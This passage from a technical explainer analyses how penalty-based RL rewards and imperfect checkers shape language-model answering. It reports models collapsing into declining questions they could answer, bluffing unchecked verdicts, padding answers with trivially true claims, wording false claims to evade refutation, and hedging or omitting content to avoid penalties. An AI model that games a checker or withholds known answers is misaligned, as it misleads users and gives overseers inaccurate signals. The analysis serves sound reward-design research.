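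This can also stop the answer rate from falling all the way to zero. In the pool above, an effective penalty of 1 changes the average gains to 0.8 and −0.6, so the average push becomes positive. With one shared score, the answer rate would fall until answers were rare and then level off, equally low for both kinds of question. If the average accuracy were below one half, the answer rate would keep falling.

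Che and colleagues checked the effect by training a decision rule with only four adjustable numbers on top of a frozen language model, using answers they had graded in advance. When answers were rare, the push from training was the same for every penalty they tried. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate at which this began by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted factor of 4.

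Some training programs discard groups in which every reply has the same reward, then sample new ones. This removes groups made up entirely of refusals, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. In the analysis, each update is stronger but requires more samples, so the average push from the reward per sampled reply stays exactly the same.

### Silence on questions the model can answer

To test the theory on complete language models, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They chose the questions so that answering every one would lose points. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on 80% of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%. The threshold was 0.82, as in the worked example.

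The model had to choose with its first token whether to answer or decline, and declining ended the reply. This let the researchers read the exact probability of answering instead of estimating it from samples. They trained the model with a method that subtracts the average reward of the other replies but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, so GRPO's change to the penalty couldn't have caused the results.

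The researchers followed 500 held-out questions from the high-accuracy group. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. Yet when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right on 94% to 97% of attempts on average. They did this 256 times for each question at several points in training. In each run, they could be confident for more than 430 of the 500 questions that the model's chance of being right had stayed above the threshold at every check, which means the model was declining questions where answering had a higher expected reward.

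Control runs tested whether the hard questions had caused this. The researchers removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions but kept the KL term for those questions, and used the same random choices as the original runs. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 at every measurement in all three pairs of runs. The losses on hard questions had therefore spread to easy ones, as the idea of a shared setting predicts.

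At the end of training, the push from the reward on a fixed batch of test questions was 0 in the silenced models and 108 in the control run. In the silenced models, the pull from the KL term on the choice to answer was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The checker's mistakes don't explain the collapse either. It compared answers with stored references and rejected some valid ones, such as alternative names. After reviewing 3,600 answers by hand, the researchers raised their estimate of accuracy on the hard questions from about 23% to between 30% and 35%. That brought average accuracy across the whole mixture to about 46%, still far below the threshold.

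They also trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B, but only once. It was more cautious from the start. When offered the option to decline, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering also collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. The median then recovered to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the average recovered only to 0.65, so the model still tended to decline many questions it could answer. In the control run, the median rose from 0.56 to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0.

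A developer who stopped the 7B run at step 5,000, before it recovered, would have had a model that answered almost nothing. Che and colleagues expected that such a late recovery could happen, but its timing depends so heavily on the details of a run that we can't infer much from one recovery about how long others would take. The 1.5B model didn't recover within 8,000 steps.

### Why some models collapse and others don't

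In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, collapse occurs only if answering every question loses points on the training set, the questions share a limited signal for deciding whether to answer, and declining is a separate action with a fixed reward. The first condition is the easiest for a developer to change, and it depends on both the penalty and the choice of questions. If a training set mixes questions with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.2, answering every question breaks even at a penalty of L = 1 when 43% of the questions are easy. At L = 4.5, 88% would have to be easy.

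This helps explain the success of *TruthRL*. With retrieved documents and L = 1, the untrained Llama model scored 5.3 on CRAG, so its answers gained points on average. At L = 4.5, the same answers would have scored about −147. So the three-way reward's good results at a penalty of 1 don't show that it would be safe at a higher penalty on the same questions.

Wei and colleagues made a model decline too much when they replaced the language-model checker with a fixed rule. The trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. They attribute this to the less reliable training signal. The analysis by Che and colleagues suggests a more specific cause. According to the language-model checker, the untrained model got about 53% of its attempts right, just above the 50% needed for answering to score better than declining. A stricter checker that rejected even a few more correct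 answers could have pushed the model below that threshold. Wei and colleagues don't report how many answers the rule rejected, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Other results fit the conditions less well. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B started with a score of −17.4 on CRAG, so its answers lost points even at L = 1. After training with the three-way reward, it declined about two thirds of the questions but still answered 24.9% correctly, down from 30.6%. If the researchers trained this version without documents, the model kept answering some questions even though answering every question was a losing policy. That wouldn't contradict the theory, in which a losing policy is necessary but not sufficient for collapse. It would mean that something else prevented collapse, perhaps a better internal signal of which questions the model could answer.

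The binary retrieval-augmented reward, another awkward case, always gives a refusal full marks, so answering can never score higher than declining. The trained model still answered 45% of PopQA questions and 73% of GPQA questions. Chen and colleagues stopped training early, used a different kind of training prompt, and chose a reward that discouraged wrong answers without favouring refusals over correct ones. Any of these differences could have kept the model answering.

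*TIAR*, a paper from a separate group, repeated the three-way reward on 656 CRAG questions as a baseline for its own method. This model also avoided collapse, averaging 67% accuracy across a large set of abstention tests. But this was a single run of 20 steps, and the penalty was again 1. The 1.5B model in the collapse experiments stopped answering within ten steps, although the settings differed too much for a direct comparison.

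A penalty of 1 is too high for some sets of questions. All but three of the models in the *AA-Omniscience* paper scored below zero at that penalty, so answering every question in a set that hard would probably lose points. Che and colleagues argue that training most of those models on such questions would at first push the models towards declining, but this assumes that each model declines whenever its confidence is below a sharp cutoff.

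Some developers try to correct how often a model declines during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), for example, lowers the reward for declining when a search assistant declines too often and raises it when the assistant declines too rarely. Che and colleagues would instead remove declining from training and have the model report its confidence.

The researchers' own evidence for collapse is still narrow. Both models came from the Qwen2.5 family and answered short factual questions, and the researchers built the training mixture so that answering every question would be a losing strategy. A single token at the start of the reply also determined whether the model answered or declined. An assistant that searches for the bridge's opening date can read several documents before it decides, and can decline in its own words. The researchers haven't tested whether these differences would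 let it keep answering the questions it knows.

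## True claims that the checker cannot confirm

The assistant lost points for a true answer when it gave the right year for the bridge with a useless quotation. Such penalties give a model an incentive to withhold even answers it is sure of. The strength of that incentive depends on both the penalty and the checker's error rates.

### How checker errors move the threshold

The threshold t = L/(1 + L) applies to the chance of passing the check. To find out how likely the answer must be to be true, let p now be the probability that it is true. Suppose the checker accepts true answers at a rate α and false ones at a lower rate β. The answer then passes with probability αp + β(1 − p), and answering pays when this is above t, which means

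p > (t − β) / (α − β).

This formula and its worked figures are arithmetic on the reward table, not published results. A perfect checker has α = 1 and β = 0, so the required confidence is t. With L = 3, the required confidence rises from 0.75 for a perfect checker to about 0.93 for one with α = 0.8 and β = 0.1.

Since p can't be above 1, no confidence is high enough once t exceeds α, which happens when L is above α/(1 − α), or 4 in this example. At L = 9, an assistant that knows for certain when the bridge opened would pass 80% of the time and lose one point per answer on average, so it would score better by saying "I don't know".

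Checker errors also shrink the gain from answering selectively. In the earlier pool of five questions, the chances of being right were 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With these error rates, the chances of passing are 0.765, 0.66, 0.52, 0.38 and 0.24. At L = 3, only the first question is still worth answering, and the best possible score falls from 1.0 to 0.06. The break-even penalty falls from 1.44 to 1.05. At a penalty of 1.2, answering everything therefore loses points on average, which it didn't with a perfect checker, so the model could drift toward declining every question.

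A developer who knows both of the checker's error rates can adjust the penalty to compensate. For the model to answer when it is at least 75% sure, the passing threshold should be 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.625, which requires a penalty of about 1.67 instead of 3.

But the same correction can't work for every topic. Suppose the checker confirms 95% of true answers about famous bridges and 50% of those about obscure ones, and accepts 10% of false answers about both. At L = 3, the assistant needs a confidence of about 0.76 to answer questions about the famous bridges, and should decline every question about the obscure ones, even at a confidence of 1. Users would think the assistant had no information about local history, but the cause would be a gap in the checker's documents.

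Research on faulty checkers is often more reassuring. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the direction of learning depends only on α − β, and that checker errors mainly slow training when this difference is positive. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) likewise multiplies the training signal by α − β. Both results concern rewards for right and wrong answers, without a separate reward for declining. Declining earns 0 whatever the checker's error rates are, so whether training favours it also depends on the average pass rate. In the example, α − β is 0.7, so training would favour true answers over false ones, but at L = 9 it would favour declining over either.

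### How often real checkers reject supported claims

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, measured the error rates of five citation checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labelled. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, ran two commercial checkers on 29,320 labelled claims from 11 datasets. They work for a company with a rival checker, which uses these two as components. The last two columns of the next table apply the formula to the published rates:

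| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Confidence needed at L = 1 | Confidence needed at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 46% | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Two commercial checkers | about 89% | about 33% | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 8% | none is enough | none is enough |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 3% | none is enough | none is enough |

With the commercial checkers, the two kinds of error cancel out at L = 3, so the required confidence is the intended 0.75. At L = 1, they would reward answers that are only 30% likely to be right. At L = 9, they would make declining the better choice even for a model that is certain, because they accept fewer than 90% of supported claims. GPT-4o rejects so many supported claims that a model that is certain would lose an average of 0.08 points per answer even at L = 1.

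These rates come from test sets and could be quite different on the answers of a model in training. The labels also record whether a passage supports a claim, so a true claim paired with the wrong passage counts as unsupported.

Much of the difference between checkers comes from how strict their cutoffs are. When Goo and colleagues adjusted three checkers to catch the same share of unsupported claims, the checkers separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well. A developer can therefore make a strict checker accept more true claims by lowering its cutoff, but it will also accept more false ones. *FactReview* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims in research papers, reports that a more lenient evidence requirement left fewer claims unverified but raised the rate of false support from 6.8% to 10.4%.

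In mathematics, a developer can find some of these errors without human labels. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites a correct answer in an equivalent form, so any checker that rejects the new version has made a mistake. To test whether a checker accepts wrong answers, a developer can change the correct answer's meaning and see whether it still passes.

### A smaller penalty for unconfirmed answers

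The developer can also penalize unconfirmed answers less than refuted ones. Suppose the checker confirms 80% of true answers, refutes half of false answers, and leaves all others unconfirmed. The penalty is u for an unconfirmed answer and stays at L = 9 for a refuted one.

A true answer earns 0.8 − 0.2u points on average, and a false one loses 4.5 + 0.5u. With u = 0.5, these are a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 4.75, so answering pays when p is above 4.75/5.45, or about 0.87. Other values of u give these thresholds:

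| Penalty for "refuted" | Penalty for "not confirmed" | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | none is enough |
| 9 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.85 |

A single penalty of 9 for both refuted and unconfirmed answers would make a model decline even when it is certain of its answer. Reducing the penalty for unconfirmed answers, u, to 0.5 brings the confidence threshold for answering close to 0.9, its value with a perfect checker. The limit of α/(1 − α), which is 4 here, then applies only to u, so the developer can penalize refuted answers as heavily as the harm requires.

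A checker can fail to confirm a claim even when it has enough evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) lists 33 claims that a fact-checking system left undecided even though it had retrieved all the evidence needed to support or refute them. A heavy penalty in such cases would punish the model for the checker's failure to interpret the evidence correctly.

Sometimes a system can replace a rejected citation instead of penalizing the answer. When the checker in Goo and colleagues' system rejects a citation, the system searches the documents it already has for a better passage and checks the claim again. In a test where a supporting passage always existed, a simple word-matching search ranked it first 69% of the time. In real use, however, the researchers found that most claims that deserved a flag had no supporting passage to cite instead.

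### Claims that nobody can check

A smaller penalty for unconfirmed answers also lowers the penalty for claims that nobody can check. Suppose the assistant claims that the bridge's engineer privately doubted the design, and no document mentions any such doubt. The claim loses 0.5 points, while a checkable answer with a 60% chance of being true loses about 1.5 on average. Declining scores 0, so this reward alone favours declining. If the developer adds more than 0.5 points for an informative reply, the uncheckable claim scores better than declining.

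The checker may also accept some of these claims. In one test in *JuryProbe* (2026), language-model judges with access to a reference text accepted 42 of 300 corrupted claims. The reference neither mentioned nor contradicted the false additions, and the judges were checking for consistency. If a checker accepts 14% of uncheckable claims, a model gains points on average by making them whenever u is below about 0.16, including when there is no penalty. A penalty of 0.5 is enough to prevent this.

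A model could also learn to word its claims so that the checker refutes fewer of the false ones. In the example above, suppose the share of false answers that the checker refutes falls from one half to one tenth. The average loss on a false answer then falls from 4.75 to 1.35 points, and the threshold falls from 0.87 to 0.66. The model would give more wrong answers, and the checker would catch a smaller share of them.

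Models learn to exploit what a lenient checker overlooks. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain access-control decisions, using a checker that ignored irrelevant reasons. The model padded its explanations, and its measured reward ended at 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that developers can't in general detect wrongly accepted answers from what they observe during training. They need to audit some answers separately, and would need to do the same if the number of unconfirmed answers suddenly rose.

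### Rewarding a verdict without checking it

Some true claims can never pass a check, so a developer may have to reward them without one. A test can show that a program has a bug, but passing tests don't prove that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether a Python function was correct. The verdict "correct" earned b points without any check. The verdict "buggy" had to come with a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and earned r points if a program confirmed the failure and 0 otherwise.

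On a buggy function, the verdict "correct" is false but always earns b, and the researchers call this a bluff. On a correct function, the same verdict is true, but the checker can't confirm it.

Let p now be the share of the model's counterexamples for buggy functions that the checker accepts. Like α earlier, p is the rate at which the checker confirms a true verdict. Reporting a bug then earns pr points on average, so the simplest prediction is that the model will keep reporting bugs if pr/b is above 1. Adding L to every score in the usual table makes declining worth b = L and a confirmed answer worth r = 1 + L. The condition pr/b > 1 then becomes L < p/(1 − p), the same limit as for a model that is certain of the truth.

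Correct functions complicate this prediction, because training on them encourages the model to say "correct", and the habit can spread to buggy ones. Let h be the probability that the model says "buggy" about a function. The average push from a group of samples is proportional to h(1 − h) times the difference in expected reward between the two verdicts. That difference is pr − b on a buggy function. On a correct one it is −c, where c is the extra reward for the right verdict. Combining the two, Bottman and Oblomkov find that a small GRPO step makes the model report more bugs in buggy functions when

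p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = sW₂c/(W₁b).

The terms have these meanings:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p̃ | The acceptance rate p, weighted towards functions on which the model gives both verdicts |
| r | The reward for a confirmed counterexample |
| b | The reward for saying "correct" without a check |
| κ | The pull towards "correct" that comes from functions that really are correct |
| W₁, W₂ | The sums of h(1 − h) over buggy and correct functions |
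| c | The reward lost by calling a correct function buggy, which equals b on the code task |
| s | How far an update on correct functions moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on other buggy functions |

If the model treats the two groups as unrelated, s is 0 and the condition reduces to the simple one. The researchers measured s at 0.89 and 0.99 in their two code models, so an update on one group moved the verdict on the other almost as much. Both p̃ and κ change during training. The derivation averages the many effects between pairs of functions, and it gives the direction of a single step, not the result of a whole run.

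### Where models stopped giving the verdict that needs evidence

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simple condition on three tasks. The code task used short Python functions, half of which had an inserted error. The second task used puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language. Each puzzle gave some facts, some rules and a goal, and the model had to say whether the goal followed. It could support "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. The researchers gave 0.6 points for "derivable" without a valid proof, so that this answer worked like "correct" in the code task. The third task used the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, with the usual rewards of 1, 0 and −L.

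They counted a run as collapsed if, at the end, the model gave the checkable verdict on at most 20% of the questions where it was right, and as surviving if it did so on at least 60%. In mathematics, they used the share of problems that the model answered. These are the closest values of pr/b on either side of the change:

| Task and model | p before training | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
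|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same after extra training | 0.77 | no collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, although several code runs between 1 and 2 still had no clear outcome. Most of the values in the table come from a single run, and the ranges for code are wide.

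The collapsed models still represented the difference between derivable and underivable Datalog puzzles internally, although their answers no longer reflected it. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to predict a puzzle's answer from the model's activations. In the ten collapsed runs with two-step proofs, the same classifier still scored derivable puzzles higher than underivable ones 92% to 99% of the time.

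All these runs used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The researchers calculate that dividing by it would have lowered the threshold for the first Datalog model to about pr/b = 0.77, but they didn't test this.

### A lottery with the same average reward

In some runs, the model kept giving the checkable verdict even though pr/b started slightly below 1. The researchers attribute this to the checker rewarding only valid evidence, which makes the model better at producing it and so raises p. If p rises far enough before the model stops giving the checkable verdict, that verdict becomes the better choice.

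To test this, they replaced the checker with a lottery that gave a reward of r at random for the verdict "underivable", with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate. The average reward was therefore the same at first, but better evidence did not increase it. With two-step proofs and pr/b = 0.95, all four models trained with the checker bluffed more at first, then recovered to give the right verdict on 68% to 85% of underivable puzzles. All four models trained with the lottery collapsed. Across nine matched pairs that started with pr/b below 1, five of the checked runs survived, two were undecided and two collapsed, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

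In the four recovering runs, the acceptance rate of the models' evidence ended 12 percentage points above its starting level. The researchers compared results on the same puzzles and attribute about 11 of those points to better evidence and only one to the models choosing easier puzzles.

They also modeled this race between bluffing and improvement, and recorded the model's predictions before starting three checked runs and three lottery runs with three-step proofs at pr/b = 0.92. The model predicted that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the checked runs survived, but they ended at 20% to 47%, while the lottery runs ended at or near zero.

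### Mathematics with an option to decline

In the mathematics runs, declining was the safe option. The untrained model got 70.1% of its attempts right, so its break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. After 100 training steps, the researchers tested each model on 500 new problems:

| Penalty | Multiple of break-even | Runs | Share of problems declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
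| 1.88 | 0.8 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 2 | 99% or more |

At four times the break-even penalty, the models declined even the problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. Che and colleagues found the same kind of behavior on factual questions.

The run at 1.25 times break-even kept answering 94% of the problems, although answering everything lost points at the start. The threshold at that penalty is about 0.75, and the model's accuracy on the problems it answered passed this level within 40 steps. At the highest penalty, the threshold is 0.90, and accuracy reached only 0.80 in one run and 0.77 in the other before the models stopped answering. A break-even penalty measured before training can therefore be slightly too low, because it doesn't account for what the model will learn.

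Accuracy on answered problems can also rise because a model skips the hard ones. But in a run with the lowest penalty, where the model hardly ever declined, accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.79 within 40 steps, so at least some of the gain was real. There was no lottery control for mathematics, and only one run at 1.25 times break-even.

### The early dip

The term κ explains why some runs got worse before they got better. At the start, the model is unsure about many questions on which the unchecked verdict is right. Training on these questions makes the model more likely to give that verdict on all questions. As the model becomes sure about them, W₂ shrinks, κ falls and this effect weakens.

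On Datalog with two-step proofs, the share of underivable puzzles that models judged correctly fell from 99% to 84–94% when they were trained at pr/b = 1.07 and 1.25, then recovered to 94–98%. The drop was much larger on code. At pr/b = 1.25, the Qwen model went from detecting 66% of buggy functions to detecting none, and had recovered only to 39% after 100 steps. Phi fell from 65% to 7% and reached 49% after 200 steps. A developer who stopped either run early would have wrongly concluded that the reward for finding bugs was too small to work.

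When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the Qwen model at the same ratio on buggy functions alone, the dip disappeared. After ten steps the model detected 92% of the bugs, compared with 26% in the run that included correct functions. But nothing in this training taught it to recognise correct code, and by step 30 it called every correct function buggy, although it had judged 80% of them correctly before training.

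### Paying too much for claims with evidence

A large reward for confirmed bugs can have the same effect even when the training set includes correct functions. The push towards "buggy" spreads to them, and above some value of pr/b it outweighs their own pull towards "correct". From measurements taken before training, the researchers put this upper limit at about 2.15 to 2.2 for both code models. They then trained each model once below the limit and once above it:

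| Model | pr/b | Buggy functions detected | Correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | before training | 66% | 80% |
| | 2 | 74% | 79% |
| | 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | before training | 65% | 74% |
| | 2 | 66% | 78% |
| | 3 | 87% | 52% |

At pr/b = 3, the models found more of the bugs but called about half of the correct functions buggy. A developer who measured only bug detection would have chosen this setting. The false reports earned nothing, since no counterexample to a correct function can pass, so the models were making them because reporting bugs was rewarded on buggy functions. The experiment tested only two ratios for each model, so it can only place the limit somewhere around 2 to 3.

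The limit is also close to 1 + κ, which is about 2.1 on the same scale. So on code, almost no ratio avoids both the early dip and the false bug reports.

### Starting generously, then cutting the reward

Bottman and Oblomkov propose lowering the reward after the model improves. The developer first trains with the checker while pr/b is above 1, which raises the model's success rate and lets κ fade. Once the success rate is high enough to keep the ratio above 1 at a lower reward, the developer cuts the reward to that level.

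The two-step Datalog model trained for 100 steps at pr/b = 3 before the reward was cut to a level that would have given the untrained model a ratio of 0.95. The success rate had by then risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, so the actual ratio after the cut was 1.06. For the next 100 steps, the model gave the right verdict on 89% to 99% of underivable puzzles. Four models trained at the lower reward from the start all fell to between 6% and 48% on these puzzles before recovering.

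The schedule made a bigger difference with three-step proofs, where the generous phase rewarded only valid proofs and lists, not unsupported verdicts. After the reward was cut, three runs never fell below 67% and ended at 78% to 82%. Three runs at the same reduced reward but without the generous phase fell to between 4% and 15% and ended at 20% to 47%.

Replacing the checker with a lottery in the generous phase showed what the checker added. The two-step model's success rate stayed at 0.76 under the lottery. After the cut, when the checker took over, the model fell to 29% and then recovered to 83%. It recovered even though the true ratio at the cut was only 0.93, so waiting for a ratio above 1 may be more cautious than necessary.

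All the tests of the schedule used Datalog, with one generously trained model for each proof length. The researchers haven't tried the equivalent in the mathematics task, which would be to start with a penalty below break-even and raise it as accuracy improves. The schedule also depends on the model getting better at supplying evidence the checker accepts. If a true claim fails because the right document is missing from the collection, practice won't make the claim more likely to pass, and the model would still have a reason to withhold it after the cut.

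## Hedging and omission in long answers

In long answers, a penalty for failed verification affects which claims a model includes and how it words them. If a user asks only what year a bridge opened, a model that withholds the correct year has to say "I don't know", and the user can see that something is missing. When asked for a history of the bridge, the model can leave out the opening date or write that the bridge opened "around the early 1930s, though accounts may vary", and the user may not notice the loss.

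### Hedges that inform and hedges that protect

A hedge informs the reader if it marks the claims that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant is sure who designed a bridge but only 80% sure when it opened. If it writes "The county engineer designed the bridge, which probably opened in 1932," the reader knows to check the date. If it adds "possibly" to both claims, the reader can't tell which is less certain, and the hedging only makes an error harder to mark wrong. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, people hedge to signal low certainty, but also to be polite and to protect their credibility if they are wrong.

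A tester can rarely tell from a single sentence which kind of hedge it contains. They have to compare the error rates of many hedged and unhedged claims. If the hedged claims are wrong no more often, the hedges carry no information about accuracy.

Well-placed hedges change what people believe. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers added hedges to exactly the turns an AI system got wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. The researchers also let the system place hedges according to its own uncertainty, and 69% of these hedges were on wrong turns. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% on the wrong turns it hedged, but from 87% to 49% on the correct turns it hedged. The results for the system's own hedges weren't statistically significant, but they suggest that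 a misplaced hedge can lead people to reject a correct answer.

A model can also avoid penalties without hedging, either by omitting claims it is unsure of or by padding the answer with claims that are true and easy to confirm but don't help answer the question.

### What one more claim is worth

Suppose a checker splits a long answer into separate claims. Each supported claim earns g points and each unsupported one loses L. Leaving a claim out earns 0, just as declining does, so by the earlier threshold formula a claim with a probability p of passing is worth including when

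p > L/(g + L).

With g = 1, this is the same threshold as for a short answer. If the developer rewards supported claims less, the threshold rises even though the penalty stays the same. At L = 3, the threshold is 0.75 when g = 1, about 0.86 when g = 0.5 and about 0.97 when g = 0.1. When g = 0, no uncertain claim is worth including, and even a certain one gets no reward. A developer can therefore cause omission by rewarding content too little as well as by penalizing errors too heavily.

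Many training rewards score the answer as a whole. The strictest gives 1 point if every claim passes and 0 if any claim fails, as the binary retrieval-augmented reward described earlier does when its checker finds a contradiction. If claims pass or fail independently, each new claim multiplies the answer's chance of passing by that claim's own chance of passing. Ten claims that each have a 95% chance all pass 60% of the time, and twenty all pass 36% of the time. The checker's mistakes compound in the same way. If it confirms each true claim 95% of the time, an answer made up of ten true claims fails 40% of the time.

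This table gives the average reward for claims with a 95% chance of passing under four rules:

| Reward | One claim | Ten claims | Twenty claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if every claim passes, otherwise 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Share of claims that pass | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Passing claims divided by all claims plus one | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 1 for each passing claim, −3 for each failing one | 0.8 | 8 | 16 |

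The all-or-nothing rule favors the shortest answer. If the reward is instead the share of claims that pass, length doesn't matter in this example. But a real model is more confident in some claims than in others, so it can raise the share by including only the claims it is most confident in.

Adding one to the total number of claims, as in the third rule, prevents a division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also creates a reason to write more. A new claim raises the expected reward whenever its chance of passing exceeds the answer's current expected reward, which is 0.86 after ten claims. If the checker doesn't test for relevance, the model can always find such a claim, such as "Bridges carry traffic over obstacles". The last rule rewards padding even more, since every safe claim adds almost a full point.

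### Answers that shrink under strict checking

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two open models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, with the all-or-nothing reward. A language model split each answer into claims and checked them against reference documents. A second term subtracted up to 0.2 points from answers that contained little information.

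They tested the models on FACTS Grounding, which asks questions about a supplied document, and on FActScore and LongFact, which don't supply one. FActScore asks for biographies, and LongFact asks for long factual answers on many topics. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B in the version where the checker also read a summary of the model's reasoning. The last two columns are calculated from the published claim counts and accuracy.

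| Test | | Answers with no failed claim | Claims per answer | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | Before | 47.1% | 8.5 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| | After | 79.4% | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| FActScore | Before | 5.0% | 16.6 | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| | After | 44.2% | 8.0 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| LongFact | Before | 38.0% | 22.6 | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| | After | 73.0% | 14.7 | 14.3 | 0.4 |

On FACTS Grounding, the model left out about three supported claims for each unsupported one it avoided, and the ratio on LongFact was similar. If a supported claim is worth 1 point, the shorter answers are better only when the penalty for an unsupported claim is above about 3 points. The biographies improved, with more supported claims and far fewer unsupported ones.

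The rise from 5.0% to 44.2% on biographies still overstates the improvement. Human readers found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the requests. A refusal contains no claims, so Wang and colleagues counted it as fully correct.

The deduction for uninformative answers was probably too small to keep answers from shrinking. An answer with one claim that the model is 95% sure of earns 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 points on average. An answer with ten such claims avoids the deduction but earns only 0.60. The fuller answer scores higher only if the model is about 98% sure of every claim.

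The researchers also tried two stronger incentives. The first gave a bonus when a judge found the new answer more informative than one from the model before training. It didn't raise the number of claims, perhaps because the judge chose the shorter, more accurate answers despite its instructions. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. It made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests. Scoring answers by the share of supported claims instead of the all-or-nothing rule changed little, which fits the arithmetic above, because neither rule rewards additional content.

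### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Claim counts can't show whether a model left out something important or only a digression. To address this, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, used a checklist for each question of the required and optional points that a good answer should cover. Two language models drafted each checklist and a third merged the drafts. Required points make up 80% of the coverage score, and optional points count only if the answer covers all the required ones.

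The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards on the same 4,000 prompts, half of which came with documents. The grounding reward gave 1 point if the checker found no unsupported sentences and 0 otherwise. They also tested the trained models on creative writing, where a judge compared each reply with one from another model.

| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative writing wins |
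|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.108 |
| Grounding, number of supported sentences, relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.206 |
| Grounding, coverage, relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.292 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.376 |

Rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers, while coverage fell from 0.459 to 0.334. Most of that fall came from biographies written without a document, where coverage dropped from 0.39 to less than 0.05 after training. Coverage of these biographies also collapsed under every other reward, including the one for coverage alone, so strict grounding can't be the main cause of that drop. With the biographies excluded, average coverage fell only from 0.48 to 0.43. Omission is clearest on questions about a supplied document, where coverage fell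 from 0.60 to 0.43 and the model wrote half as many claims.

The researchers repeated the experiment on a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In early runs, its answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so they added a fixed penalty for answers that were too short to judge. Even with this safeguard, the grounding reward cut coverage from 0.36 to 0.22 while raising the share of fully grounded answers from 0.21 to 0.50. (The paper's summary table appears to swap this model's results for two rewards, so these figures are averages of its separate test results.)

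A reward that weighted grounding and coverage equally did much better on this model, keeping the share of fully grounded answers at 0.50 and raising coverage to 0.46. The model therefore didn't have to leave out required content to avoid unsupported claims. On Qwen3-4B, the same reward raised the share of fully grounded answers only to 0.26, compared with 0.41 for the grounding reward, so the effect of rewarding coverage on grounding depends on the model.

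This combined reward discourages omission. Suppose a question has ten required points, covering each one adds 0.04 to the reward, and the judge gives that credit whether or not the claim is true. A failed claim loses the 0.5 points for grounding, so when nothing else in the answer is at risk, a claim is worth including if it has at least a 92% chance of passing. If the answer already contains nine claims that each have a 95% chance of passing, the grounding points are more likely to be lost anyway, and the threshold falls to about 87%. Combining an all-or-nothing term with a reward for content can therefore make a model less careful as its answer grows.

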